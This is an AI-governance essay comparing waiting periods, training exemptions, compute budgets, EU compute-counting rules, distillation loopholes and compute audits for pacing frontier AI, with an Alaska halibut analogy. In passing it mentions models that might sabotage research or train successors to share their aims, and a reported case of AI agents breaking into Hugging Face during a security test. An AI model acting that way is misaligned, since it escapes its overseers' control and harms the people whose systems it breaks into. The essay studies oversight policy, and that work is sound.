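AI models now do a good deal of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that companies should slow down without stopping training. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time to work on safety.

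In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law with five principles, one of which is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones would be barred from helping to build its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. The wording comes from a passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026).

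Anthropic itself adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), the company may lengthen the 14 days over time, and the gap between 14 days and 60 reflects commercial pressure.

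Two weeks, or ten business days, is also short by the standard of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the code as calling at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. But the testing doesn't all have to fit within the 14 days, because testers can start earlier on saved checkpoints and Anthropic presents its wait as a speed limit.

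The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had asked for far more in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that companies should use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The group wanted the delay to slow the loop in which AI speeds up its own development, and to postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

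elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, give two versions of such a lag. Under one, the model must be a certain age. Under the other, a newer model is acceptable if it is no more capable than the models of that age. The second version would let a company train a cheaper replacement for an old model, but then an auditor would have to compare their abilities as well as their dates.

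### A count that starts with a fingerprint

Anthropic's promise lets Anthropic decide when a model's training has finished and whether the model advances the frontier. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), by a user of the online forum LessWrong, proposes a more exact rule. The count would start when the developer files a hash of a saved checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. It changes if the weights change, so a developer can't start the count with one model and then use another. The auditor doesn't need a copy of the model, which avoids creating another copy that could be stolen.

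A legislature would set the wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The wait is expected to rise because more capable models may have faults that take longer to appear, for example in swarms of agents, long tasks or models with memory. The same reasoning applies to the gap between dosing the first two volunteers in a drug trial.

During the wait, staff may use the saved checkpoint only for safety testing, but the developer may continue training it. She considered blocking further training too, but decided against it for two reasons. If every submission stopped the run, developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing. They would also keep finding better algorithms during the wait, and could apply them all at once when training resumed.

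A developer that filed a checkpoint every day would therefore have a 10-day-old checkpoint cleared for use every day. On a cluster that sustains 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the model in training would by then have received another 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. So the rule controls how far a company's use of its models lags behind its training, but does not limit the training.

The wait covers a family of models once any saved checkpoint in it is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Weak models are exempt. Comparing against that last model is a good choice, because a developer can't avoid the rule through a series of improvements that are each too small to count. But someone has to measure a model's ability to know whether the wait applies, and the same is true of Amodei's "significantly greater capabilities". An exemption that ends on a fixed date, such as 1 March, needs no such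 measurement.

In an emergency, such as a harmful model already causing damage, the design lets the auditor release one named saved checkpoint early to deal with that incident. The standards body then confirms or revokes the decision.

In a waiting period, what has to wait matters as much as how long. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back a public release without also delaying development and internal use. The company can then keep using the model for its own research while everyone else waits, so the delay may widen its lead.

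### How much delay the waits would cause

The AI Futures Project has a model of AI progress that can estimate the effect of rules such as waiting periods. It rates a company by its effective compute, added up over all the training it has done. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. How fast they find them depends on the chips available for experiments and on the people and AI models doing the work, and each discovery makes the next one harder. As AI models improve, they speed up the research that improves them. A waiting period slows this loop because the AI models doing the research are always a little out of date.

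The table gives the estimated delays. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to a later milestone, superintelligence (ASI).

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
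| Wait of 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Wait of 14 days | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| Wait of 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |

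For the later milestones the delay is longer than the wait, because slower research makes the next model arrive later, and then that model has to wait as well. But none of the delays comes near the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

By a rough calculation, the difference is slight. If effective compute grows 40-fold a year, fourfold from more training and tenfold from better algorithms, a model that is 60 days old has about 55 per cent of the newest model's effective compute, and one that is 14 days old has about 87 per cent. The waiting period also doesn't affect the company's chips, and in the AI Futures Project's model the supply of chips for experiments limits research more than the supply of researchers does.

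Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated the benefit of the 14 days more simply. He assumed that reaching the point of no return would take six more generations of models and that no progress would happen during each wait, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. He meant this as a generous estimate and still thought it pitiful. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half as long, largely because their calculation assumes that research continues during the wait.

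These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland's are medians of wide distributions, and for the longer wait he generously assumed that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The 14-day figures hold only if Anthropic keeps the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. The conclusion that a wait of weeks causes a delay of weeks or months, not years, seems fairly safe because it follows from the small gap between the newest model and the one before.

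### Why six weeks buys two or three days

The longest interruption Anthropic has actually made corresponds to the smallest number in the table. The company postponed a pretraining run, but its researchers kept working, and in the AI Futures Project's model most progress comes from research.

The same made-up growth rates give a similar answer. If a company's training speed grows fourfold a year, all its past training equals about 9 months at today's speed. A year from now, the total will equal about 35 months at today's speed. Skipping six weeks now would reduce that total by 1.4 months, or 4 per cent. If effective compute grows 40-fold a year, the company makes up that 4 per cent in about four days.

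This method underestimates the delay. It multiplies total FLOP by the latest algorithmic gain, as if each new algorithm had improved all the training already done, but a real company benefits only when it trains again. Lifland thinks his estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei defends the six weeks as "very substantial" because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". For a company three months ahead of its rivals, six weeks is about half the lead. He and Lifland can both be right, since Amodei is describing what Anthropic gives up by delaying and Lifland is estimating how much later dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic also used the extra time to move staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. That count means little without knowing how serious the issues were,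 but a forecast of when AI reaches some level of ability doesn't measure better protection of the weights.

A gap in training only weakly limits a developer that can keep doing research. If an exemption expires and the developer waits three months for a renewal, it can resume from its saved checkpoint with algorithms it improved during the wait. A drafter who wants the gap to hold back the developer's progress would have to restrict research as well. elifland and romeo would ideally combine waiting periods with caps on research compute. They rate the caps alone as about equal to waiting periods alone, or slightly better.

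### What a year has been worth

Anyone who sets an exemption at one year has some idea of how much AI can improve in that time, but that idea may not stay accurate for long. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The first four rows below come from Epoch AI's dated list of models, and the last comes from its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*.

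| End of November | Best model so far | Score | Gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 7.2 |
| 2024 | o1-mini | 136.4 | 10.6 |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 17.6 |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 20 |

A two-year exemption granted in November 2022 would have covered a gain of about 18 points, and one granted in November 2024 a gain of about 38. In an analysis of the first part of this period, Epoch found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two before that. It dated the change to April 2024, around when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering.

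The early scores are imprecise. GPT-4's could plausibly be anywhere from 115 to 133, so the gains for 2023 and 2024 might each be off by several points. A point on the index also may not add the same amount of danger at 170 as at 120. Even so, an official who had set an exemption's length by the 2023 pace would have been wrong by a factor of more than two within a couple of years.

The pace of improvement may change again. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A moratorium would tend to slow improvement, because an exempted developer would have fewer competitors to learn from and perhaps less reason to hurry. Nobody has data on how fast a developer improves its models when most others have stopped.

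### Halibut seasons of a single day

For years, regulators of the halibut fishery off Alaska set a total catch for each area and closed the season when they expected the boats to have reached it. No boat had its own share, so a captain's income depended on catching fish before the others did. Owners bought bigger boats and better gear, newcomers joined, and regulators shortened the season to keep the catch within the total. The season lasted for months in the early 1970s, but by the early 1990s it had shrunk in the main areas to two or three openings a year of about 24 hours each.

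In the central Gulf of Alaska, boats caught more than 20 million pounds of halibut (about 9,000 tonnes) in those few days. Crews went out whatever the weather and left behind gear they had no time to haul in. So much fish reached the docks at once that processors froze most of it.

In 1995 the government gave each eligible owner a fixed percentage of the total halibut catch, based on past landings. Captains could then fish when the weather and the price were good, and the season that year ran 245 days. Owners could also sell or combine their quotas. The number of boats landing halibut fell from about 3,450 in 1994 to about 2,060 in 1995, and some people who had worked on those boats lost work.

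In *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, published in *Nature*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) matched each of 39 United States fisheries that had adopted catch shares (secure individual portions of the total catch) with a similar fishery that had not. They compared how the seasons in both changed from before the new rules to after. Pooling all the fisheries and combining separate estimates for each pair both gave strong evidence that catch shares lengthen seasons, which suggests that halibut was not a special case.

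Catch shares were not assigned at random, so the fisheries that adopted them may have differed from their matches in ways the researchers couldn't see. Still, 39 matched comparisons are much better evidence than the halibut case alone, and they support the explanation that crews hurry because the rules reward hurrying.

The surf clam fishery off the mid-Atlantic states is a closer match to a training exemption, because each boat had its own allowance of time. Owners fitted larger dredges to catch more clams per hour, so regulators cut the hours. By 1990 a boat could fish for only six hours every other week. Regulators then replaced the hours with individual quotas, and within a few years more than half the boats had left the fishery.

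### Adding chips inside a fixed window

A thirty-day training exemption would encourage the same behaviour, because a developer with ten times the chips would get ten times the training. A developer that knew the opening date a year ahead could book the chips, clean the data and debug the code beforehand, just as halibut crews baited their hooks before an opening. To offset a tenfold increase in chips, the regulator would have to cut the thirty days to three. Outside testers would then have three days to notice anything wrong, and engineers with three days to finish a run would be reluctant to stop for them.

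Fisheries regulators solved the problem by giving each boat its own catch quota. The equivalent for a training run is a compute budget, under which a developer gains nothing by finishing early except an earlier product. A regulator could also specify the hardware in the permit, for example by allowing thirty days of training on a named cluster. Salmon boats in Alaska's Bristol Bay may be no longer than 32 feet, so owners ordered much wider ones. Similarly, an AI developer confined to a fixed cluster would work harder on its algorithms.

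The comparison with fishing has limits. Boats compete for one stock of fish, so each boat's catch leaves less for the others. One developer's training doesn't use up another's allowance, so the pressure to hurry would come from the expiry date and the market. If only one company had an exemption, it might not hurry at all. Developers also can't compress a run indefinitely, because training steps happen in sequence and chips spend more time exchanging data as their number grows. Individual quotas work well in fishing partly because they directly limit what the regulator wants to limit, such as tonnes of halibut. A compute budget would lack this advantage, because FLOPs are only a rough guide to what an AI model can do.

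### What dates do well

Halibut regulators could keep the catch roughly within its limit for years with little more than a calendar, because everybody could see whether boats were out on a closed day. An AI training exemption with an expiry date has some of the same advantage. Competitors, journalists and foreign governments all know when it ends, and an employee who sees the training job still running a day later knows the company is in breach, even without access to its FLOP totals. Under a compute budget, hardly anyone outside the company can tell how close it is to the limit.

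A waiting period is harder to check, since outsiders can't see which model a company's engineers are using. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose detailed logs of a company's computing work. For each internal use of a model, the log would record the user, the model, the time and any research jobs that resulted. An auditor could search those logs for uses of a model before its waiting period ended.

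An expiry date also forces a review when a compute budget or an evaluation checkpoint would not. Suppose that in spring 2026 a regulator had granted a company an exemption with a compute budget, and that the company was still waiting for its chips in the summer. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security test. The break-in was one of the two things that convinced Amodei that the industry had to slow down, and it would probably have changed a regulator's view of what a safe run looks like. But the company would not have used any of its budget, and no evaluation would have been due because no training was under way. Officials could have reopened the case themselves if somebody had remembered it. A one-year expiry would have required them to review it by spring 2027.

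That one-year limit would need revision. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the waiting period, and annawang thinks hers may have to grow as models become more capable. Exemptions should instead get shorter if progress keeps accelerating, since each month of training would move the model further from the one officials approved.

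## Compute budgets under European counting rules and proposed audits

A compute budget removes the incentive to rush training before a deadline, but the regulator has to count the FLOP, and the total depends heavily on which computation is included. The European Union has published detailed counting rules. It uses them to decide which safety duties a developer has, but a drafter could also use them to decide when a training exemption has run out.

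### Counting from the chips or from the model

One method starts from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the total FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they run, in seconds, and H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second. U is the share of that peak the chips reach, which is well below 100 per cent because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

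One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model that took 370,000 H100 chip-hours, or about 1.33 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and the Commission assumes that the chips reached half of it, which gives a total of about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At 35 per cent of peak speed, the total would be 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

The other method starts from the model's architecture. For many language models the formula is

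C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 arises because predicting a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more. A model with 3.8 billion weights that trains on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, however well its chips perform. The formula only suits networks in which every weight works on every token. Many recent models use just some of their weights for each token, and the developer has to count those.

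The architecture method converts a compute budget into a token count that engineers can put in the training program. Suppose the drug company from the treaty example has a budget of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a model with 100 billion weights. Training on each token takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the budget lasts for 8.3 trillion tokens. An inspector could read the token counter at any time and see how much of the budget was left.

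The Commission accepts either method, as long as the developer believes its figure is accurate to within 30 per cent. That margin is good enough for deciding who has to file a report. On a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP, however, it would be 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about ten times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A regulator could accept a rough figure in the application and require the token count once training began.

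### What happens at 10²⁵ FLOP

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The threshold is only indicative. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and can only transcribe speech passes both parts of the test, but the Commission wouldn't regard it as general-purpose. An exemption for specialised models could use a similar rule, with a compute threshold for most cases and a judgement about what the model can do for the rest.

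The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run starts, which they can do because they have to reserve the chips in advance. A developer whose estimate passes the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate and explaining how it calculated it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep tracking actual and expected compute for as long as the model exists.

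The EU AI Act doesn't require approval for a training run, but it does contain something like an exemption. A developer may argue that its model isn't among the most advanced even though it passed the compute threshold. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides, so a slow decision doesn't help it, as it can help an American reactor operator awaiting a licence renewal. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it tells the developer. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. The exemption therefore lasts as long as the facts behind it hold, though the Commission depends on the developer to report changes.

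The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will follow them when it enforces the Act, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards on general-purpose models.

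The 10²⁵ figure is also becoming outdated. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that the figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

### Which compute counts

The Commission's general rule is to count all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities when deciding whether the model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. That includes pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which is training data that an AI model produces. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find the 10.

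The Commission's count of training compute leaves out testing, experiments that only inform the engineers, and calculations that a training program repeats to save memory. It also leaves out auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry group of large AI companies, has a shorter set of rules. The table compares them.

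| Kind of compute | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Operations on less precise numbers | Count in full | Count in full |
| Recalculation to save memory | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Discarded versions of the model | Probably don't count, as research | Don't count |
| Private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Counts | No rule |
| Models merged into one | All their training counts | All counts if the developer then trains the merged model further |
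| Larger model that teaches a smaller one | Its training doesn't count | No rule |
| Accepted inaccuracy | 30 per cent of the total | Simplifications worth under 5 per cent |

Leaving out tests makes sense for a compute budget too. If tests counted towards the budget, a developer would have to give up some training for each one and would run fewer tests. The regulator would need to check that jobs labelled as tests didn't also produce training data.

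The Forum also proposes that a developer with several versions of one model above a threshold should report only the best version in each period of, say, six months. This saves work, but the developer may choose which version is best, and the version with the highest general scores may not be the most useful to hackers.

### The distillation loophole

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "parent". The student can acquire much of the parent's ability with a small fraction of the compute. The Commission doesn't require the developer to count the FLOP that went into the parent, which is hard to reconcile with its general rule of counting all compute that contributes to a model's abilities.

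Suppose a company has already trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when a moratorium begins, and it then gets an exemption with a budget of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It uses the old model to generate 5 trillion tokens of training data for a new one. The old model uses 200 billion weights for each token, and generating a token takes about two operations per weight, so the data takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, that counts against the budget, which leaves 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the new model. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the old model doesn't count, though the new model gets much of its ability from the old one.

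The company could avoid counting even the 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The company could therefore post its parent model's output online before training on it, though competitors could then use that output too.

If the Commission counted the parent's compute, every small model that a company distilled from a frontier model to run on a phone would look like a frontier model itself, despite being much weaker. The parent also has its own duties under the Act if it is on the European market. These reasons for excluding the parent's compute apply less well to a training moratorium, where the parent may predate the halt or have weights that anybody can download.

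*Compute Thresholds* proposes counting the training of every model that produced training data, which closes the loophole but makes the total hard to calculate when the data comes from somebody else's model. A simpler rule for an exemption would leave these parent models out of the total and require the developer to name them in the application. The regulator could then refuse a run if any parent model was above the moratorium's limit.

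### Where one run ends

During a long training run, crashes usually force the developer to repeat the steps since the last saved checkpoint. On a cluster that sustains 10²⁰ FLOP per second, losing six hours of work wastes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as DeepSeek-V3 took in total. A compute count based on chip use would normally include the lost work, but one based on the tokens that shaped the final weights would not.

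Branches raise a bigger problem. A developer with a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP could train to 8 × 10²⁵, copy the checkpoint, finish the run in five different ways at 2 × 10²⁵ each, and keep the best result. This would use 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but under the Forum's rule the developer would report 10²⁶. The Forum argues that nothing from the discarded branches is explicitly in the final model. But choosing the best of five usually gives a better model than training one, so a budget should probably count all five. It could exclude steps repeated after a crash, as long as the logs show the crash.

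The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after pretraining, even after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a compute budget followed that rule, each small round of post-training would count toward it, and the developer could not change the model further once the budget was used up. A literal reading of MIRI's treaty draft would let the developer keep adding such rounds.

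Another company can use much more compute to modify the model before it takes on a provider's duties. The Commission regards it as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original. For an original of 10²⁶ FLOP, that is 3.3 × 10²⁵, about three times the 10²⁵ FLOP that marks a new model as risky. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's total, the limit falls to a third of 10²⁵, which is ten times lower in this example.

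The Commission made the limit proportional because retraining a large model on a given amount of data takes more FLOP than retraining a small one. That is fair to companies of different sizes, but under a moratorium it would give the most capable models the largest allowances. Several companies could also modify a model in turn, each staying under the one-third limit. An exemption could prevent this by attaching the budget to the weights, so that anyone who trained them further could use only what remained.

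Under all of these rules, using a finished model counts as training only when the developer trains on its output, in which case it counts as synthetic data generation.

### What the same budget buys next year

A budget of 10²⁶ FLOP will produce a better model next year than it does now, and effective compute adjusts for the difference. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the definition:

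effective compute = training compute × compute efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods have cut the FLOP needed for a given ability since a reference date. If the gain is 3, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces about the same ability as a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have on the reference date.

Estimates of how quickly the gain grows vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post of February 2026, collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a range of two- to sixfold. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60.

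The table shows how four estimates affect a compute budget. The last two columns give the FLOP that would be needed to match the ability that 10²⁶ FLOP produces today, if the rate continued.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Equivalent after one year | Equivalent after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | 1.6× | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 study, as cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) | 2.8× | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
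| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | 10× | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 60× | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² |

These estimates measure somewhat different things. Gundlach holds the amount of data and the size of the model fixed, which isolates the algorithms. MIRI's figure tracks the model that has reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and it depends on subjective weights for the different levels. A model that catches up with less compute may also have learned from the outputs of one trained with more, in which case the data would reflect the distillation loophole. The tenfold figure is the median of a few values that run from 2 to 400, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method as quite unreliable. Around three- or fourfold seems the best single guess for progress from new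 algorithms, but a regulator worried about low-compute imitations of existing models should expect a faster rate.

To hold ability constant, the regulator would have to divide the compute budget each year by the efficiency gain. The limits in *Compute Thresholds* rise instead, because they are meant to let AI advance slowly. The regulator could publish a schedule of reductions so that developers could plan around it, but if the assumed rate of efficiency gain were badly wrong, the budget soon would be too. After two years, a budget divided by 10 each year would be about one-thirteenth the size of one divided by 2.8 each year.

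The regulator could instead measure the developer's own efficiency gain. Engineers would train small models with the old and new methods and compare how many FLOP each needed to reach the same error. This would capture improvements the developer has kept secret. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that some improvements help more at larger scale, and that the measured gain depends on the reference model. A small test could therefore understate what the new methods do in a full-size run.

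The same research suggests that much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from growing compute budgets rather than a steady supply of new ideas. If so, a moratorium that stopped this growth would also slow algorithmic progress, and an index based on past rates would cut exempted budgets too much. Cutting too much would be safer than cutting too little, but it would be expensive for the drug company.

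A compute budget that lapses unless the developer starts within three months of approval could do without an index at all but the highest rates. Over three months, a 2.8-fold annual rate gives a gain of about 30 per cent, which is the same as the Commission's margin for error, and even the 60-fold rate gives less than a threefold gain. Some AI companies' safety policies already space their evaluations by effective compute, so those companies face the same measurement problem.

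### Ability that the training count misses

Training compute, measured in FLOP, used to be a fairly good guide to a model's ability. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, and a larger pretraining run reliably gave a stronger model. Developers now get much of their improvement from distillation, synthetic data and training models to reason at length, and regulators' rules often don't count the compute these methods use.

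The Commission's inclusive counting rule is better than most. The answers a model writes during reinforcement learning appear to be private synthetic data, so on a natural reading the rule counts the compute used to generate all of them, including the failures. But two runs with the same total can still produce models with very different abilities. A developer that uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of a 10²⁶ FLOP budget for reinforcement learning may get a model that is much better at programming than one trained only to predict text with the same budget, or a worse one if the practice problems are poor.

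A model can also improve after training stops, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes methods such as letting it reason for longer before it answers, or running many copies and picking the best answer. The compute these methods use falls outside any training budget. An exempted model that was harmless when the budget ran out could become more capable a year later, with no change to its weights, because somebody had found a better way to use it.

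A drafter who sets a compute budget has to leave a safety margin for better algorithms and for gains made after training. The size of that margin is a guess, but a regulator could reduce the guesswork by testing the finished model with ample computing time and retesting it when new ways of using models appear.

### Why regulators count compute anyway

Despite these faults, compute has two practical advantages. A developer and a regulator can agree on the limit before the run starts and track compute use during it. A compute budget also stops training at the agreed point even if nobody has noticed anything wrong.

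Counting compute also takes comparatively little work, since the developer already tracks its chips and data. The Commission chose compute partly because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number, and is reasonably easy to estimate.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper on AI regulation, recommends using compute as a first filter to find models that deserve further evaluation and risk assessment. The Frontier Model Forum takes a similar view and would prefer thresholds based on ability once good ones exist. Neither proposes using compute to end a permission. But the case for a filter also supports a cautious budget, because a developer that reaches the limit can apply for more and the regulator can look closely before agreeing.

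The argument weakens as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* warns that people will eventually be able to train dangerous models on small clusters that no one monitors. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, governing AI through compute would probably stop working. This threatens the moratorium more than the exemption, since a company that could train unnoticed wouldn't bother to apply for an exemption.

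### How an auditor could check the total

According to *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size*, today's compute thresholds depend entirely on what developers report. Rival countries bound by a treaty could hardly accept relying on those reports.

For a run that a developer has declared, an auditor can calculate the total in both ways and compare. Suppose 25,000 H100s ran for 90 days. At peak speed they would have done 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer reports 6 × 10²⁵ from the model's architecture, the chips reached only about 31 per cent of their peak on the declared run. The auditor should be able to tell from the logs whether the chips were simply inefficient or ran at 47 per cent and did a third of that work, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on something else.

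An undeclared run is harder to find because the auditor doesn't know which chips to look at. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any restriction on AI development has this weakness, since a company can obey the rule on the chips auditors can see and break it on others. A regulator that approves training runs therefore needs a full inventory of the company's chips and an account of what each was doing.

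The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would provide such an account. The company would convert different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sort the logged jobs by purpose, using AI and human reviewers. It would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, in a document that carries penalties for false statements. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it did not class as research on making AI more capable. Larger projects would be more likely to be sampled, and an outside auditor would verify the result.

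The audit's designers say the basic version wouldn't withstand a company determined to cheat. They estimate that additional checks could keep the error at about 6 per cent even under strong pressure to deceive, but the system is still a proposal and nobody has yet tried to cheat it.

Whether 6 per cent is small depends on the total. For a single run with a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP, it is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is tolerable. But if the total is everything a company computes, one with chips that sustain 10²¹ FLOP per second, roughly two million H100s at half their peak, could hide 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second and train an extra model of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 days. Auditors of an exempted run at a large company would therefore have to look hardest at the rest of the company. Audits would be easier at a small drug company that rents one cluster, since a hidden run on 6 per cent of it would take far longer.

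### A cap on research that never runs out

Dean and Larsen want the disclosures mainly to enforce a cap. In their example, a company without restrictions spends 66 per cent of its compute on capabilities research, which includes training more capable models and the experiments behind them. They propose capping this share at 15 per cent and using the freed compute for customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

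A year is much longer than the few months the proposed waiting periods would give, because a cap slows experiments as well as training. Lifland adds that if a rule delays only training runs, others may steal the better algorithms developed in the meantime. The one-year figure comes from a rough calculation by people who say they aren't very confident in any particular detail. They think a year most likely won't be enough, and would use it to set up a more lasting regime.

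The cap is a share of a company's compute, so it limits the rate of research compute but not the total. A company that may use 15 per cent of its compute on research can do so indefinitely. With chips that sustain 10²¹ FLOP per second, 15 per cent is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under eight days.

The research compute allowed under a percentage cap also grows when the company buys chips. Cutting research from 66 to 15 per cent of compute reduces it by a factor of 4.4, but if the company's total compute tripled every year, research compute would return to its old level in about 16 months. elifland and romeo expect a cap to slow progress immediately and a deployment lag to slow it more in the long term, which is partly why they would combine the two.

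Cutting capabilities research may not be the best way to make AI safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 per cent in another. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one further percentage point.

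That result depends on two assumptions. In Gan's model, the regulator may postpone each new ability only for a limited time, so slower research can't help much, and extra safety compute reliably produces safety. Someone who supports a moratorium would probably reject both. The result is more useful for governments that have already decided to let AI development continue at close to full speed.

The budget would end an exempted developer's training run, and the cap would limit how much the company's algorithms improved before it applied for the next run. The cap would work better as a fixed amount than as a share of the company's compute, because a fixed amount would not rise if the company doubled its chips. In the example, a 15 per cent share comes to about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP of research a month.

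## Evaluation intervals in AI companies' safety policies

A compute budget stops a training run at an agreed amount of compute, whatever the model can do by then. To stop the run when the model becomes dangerous, someone has to test the model during training and decide how often. AI companies have already had to make that decision for their own models. METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. Nine of the policies covered how often to test a model, and eight gave conditions for halting its development.

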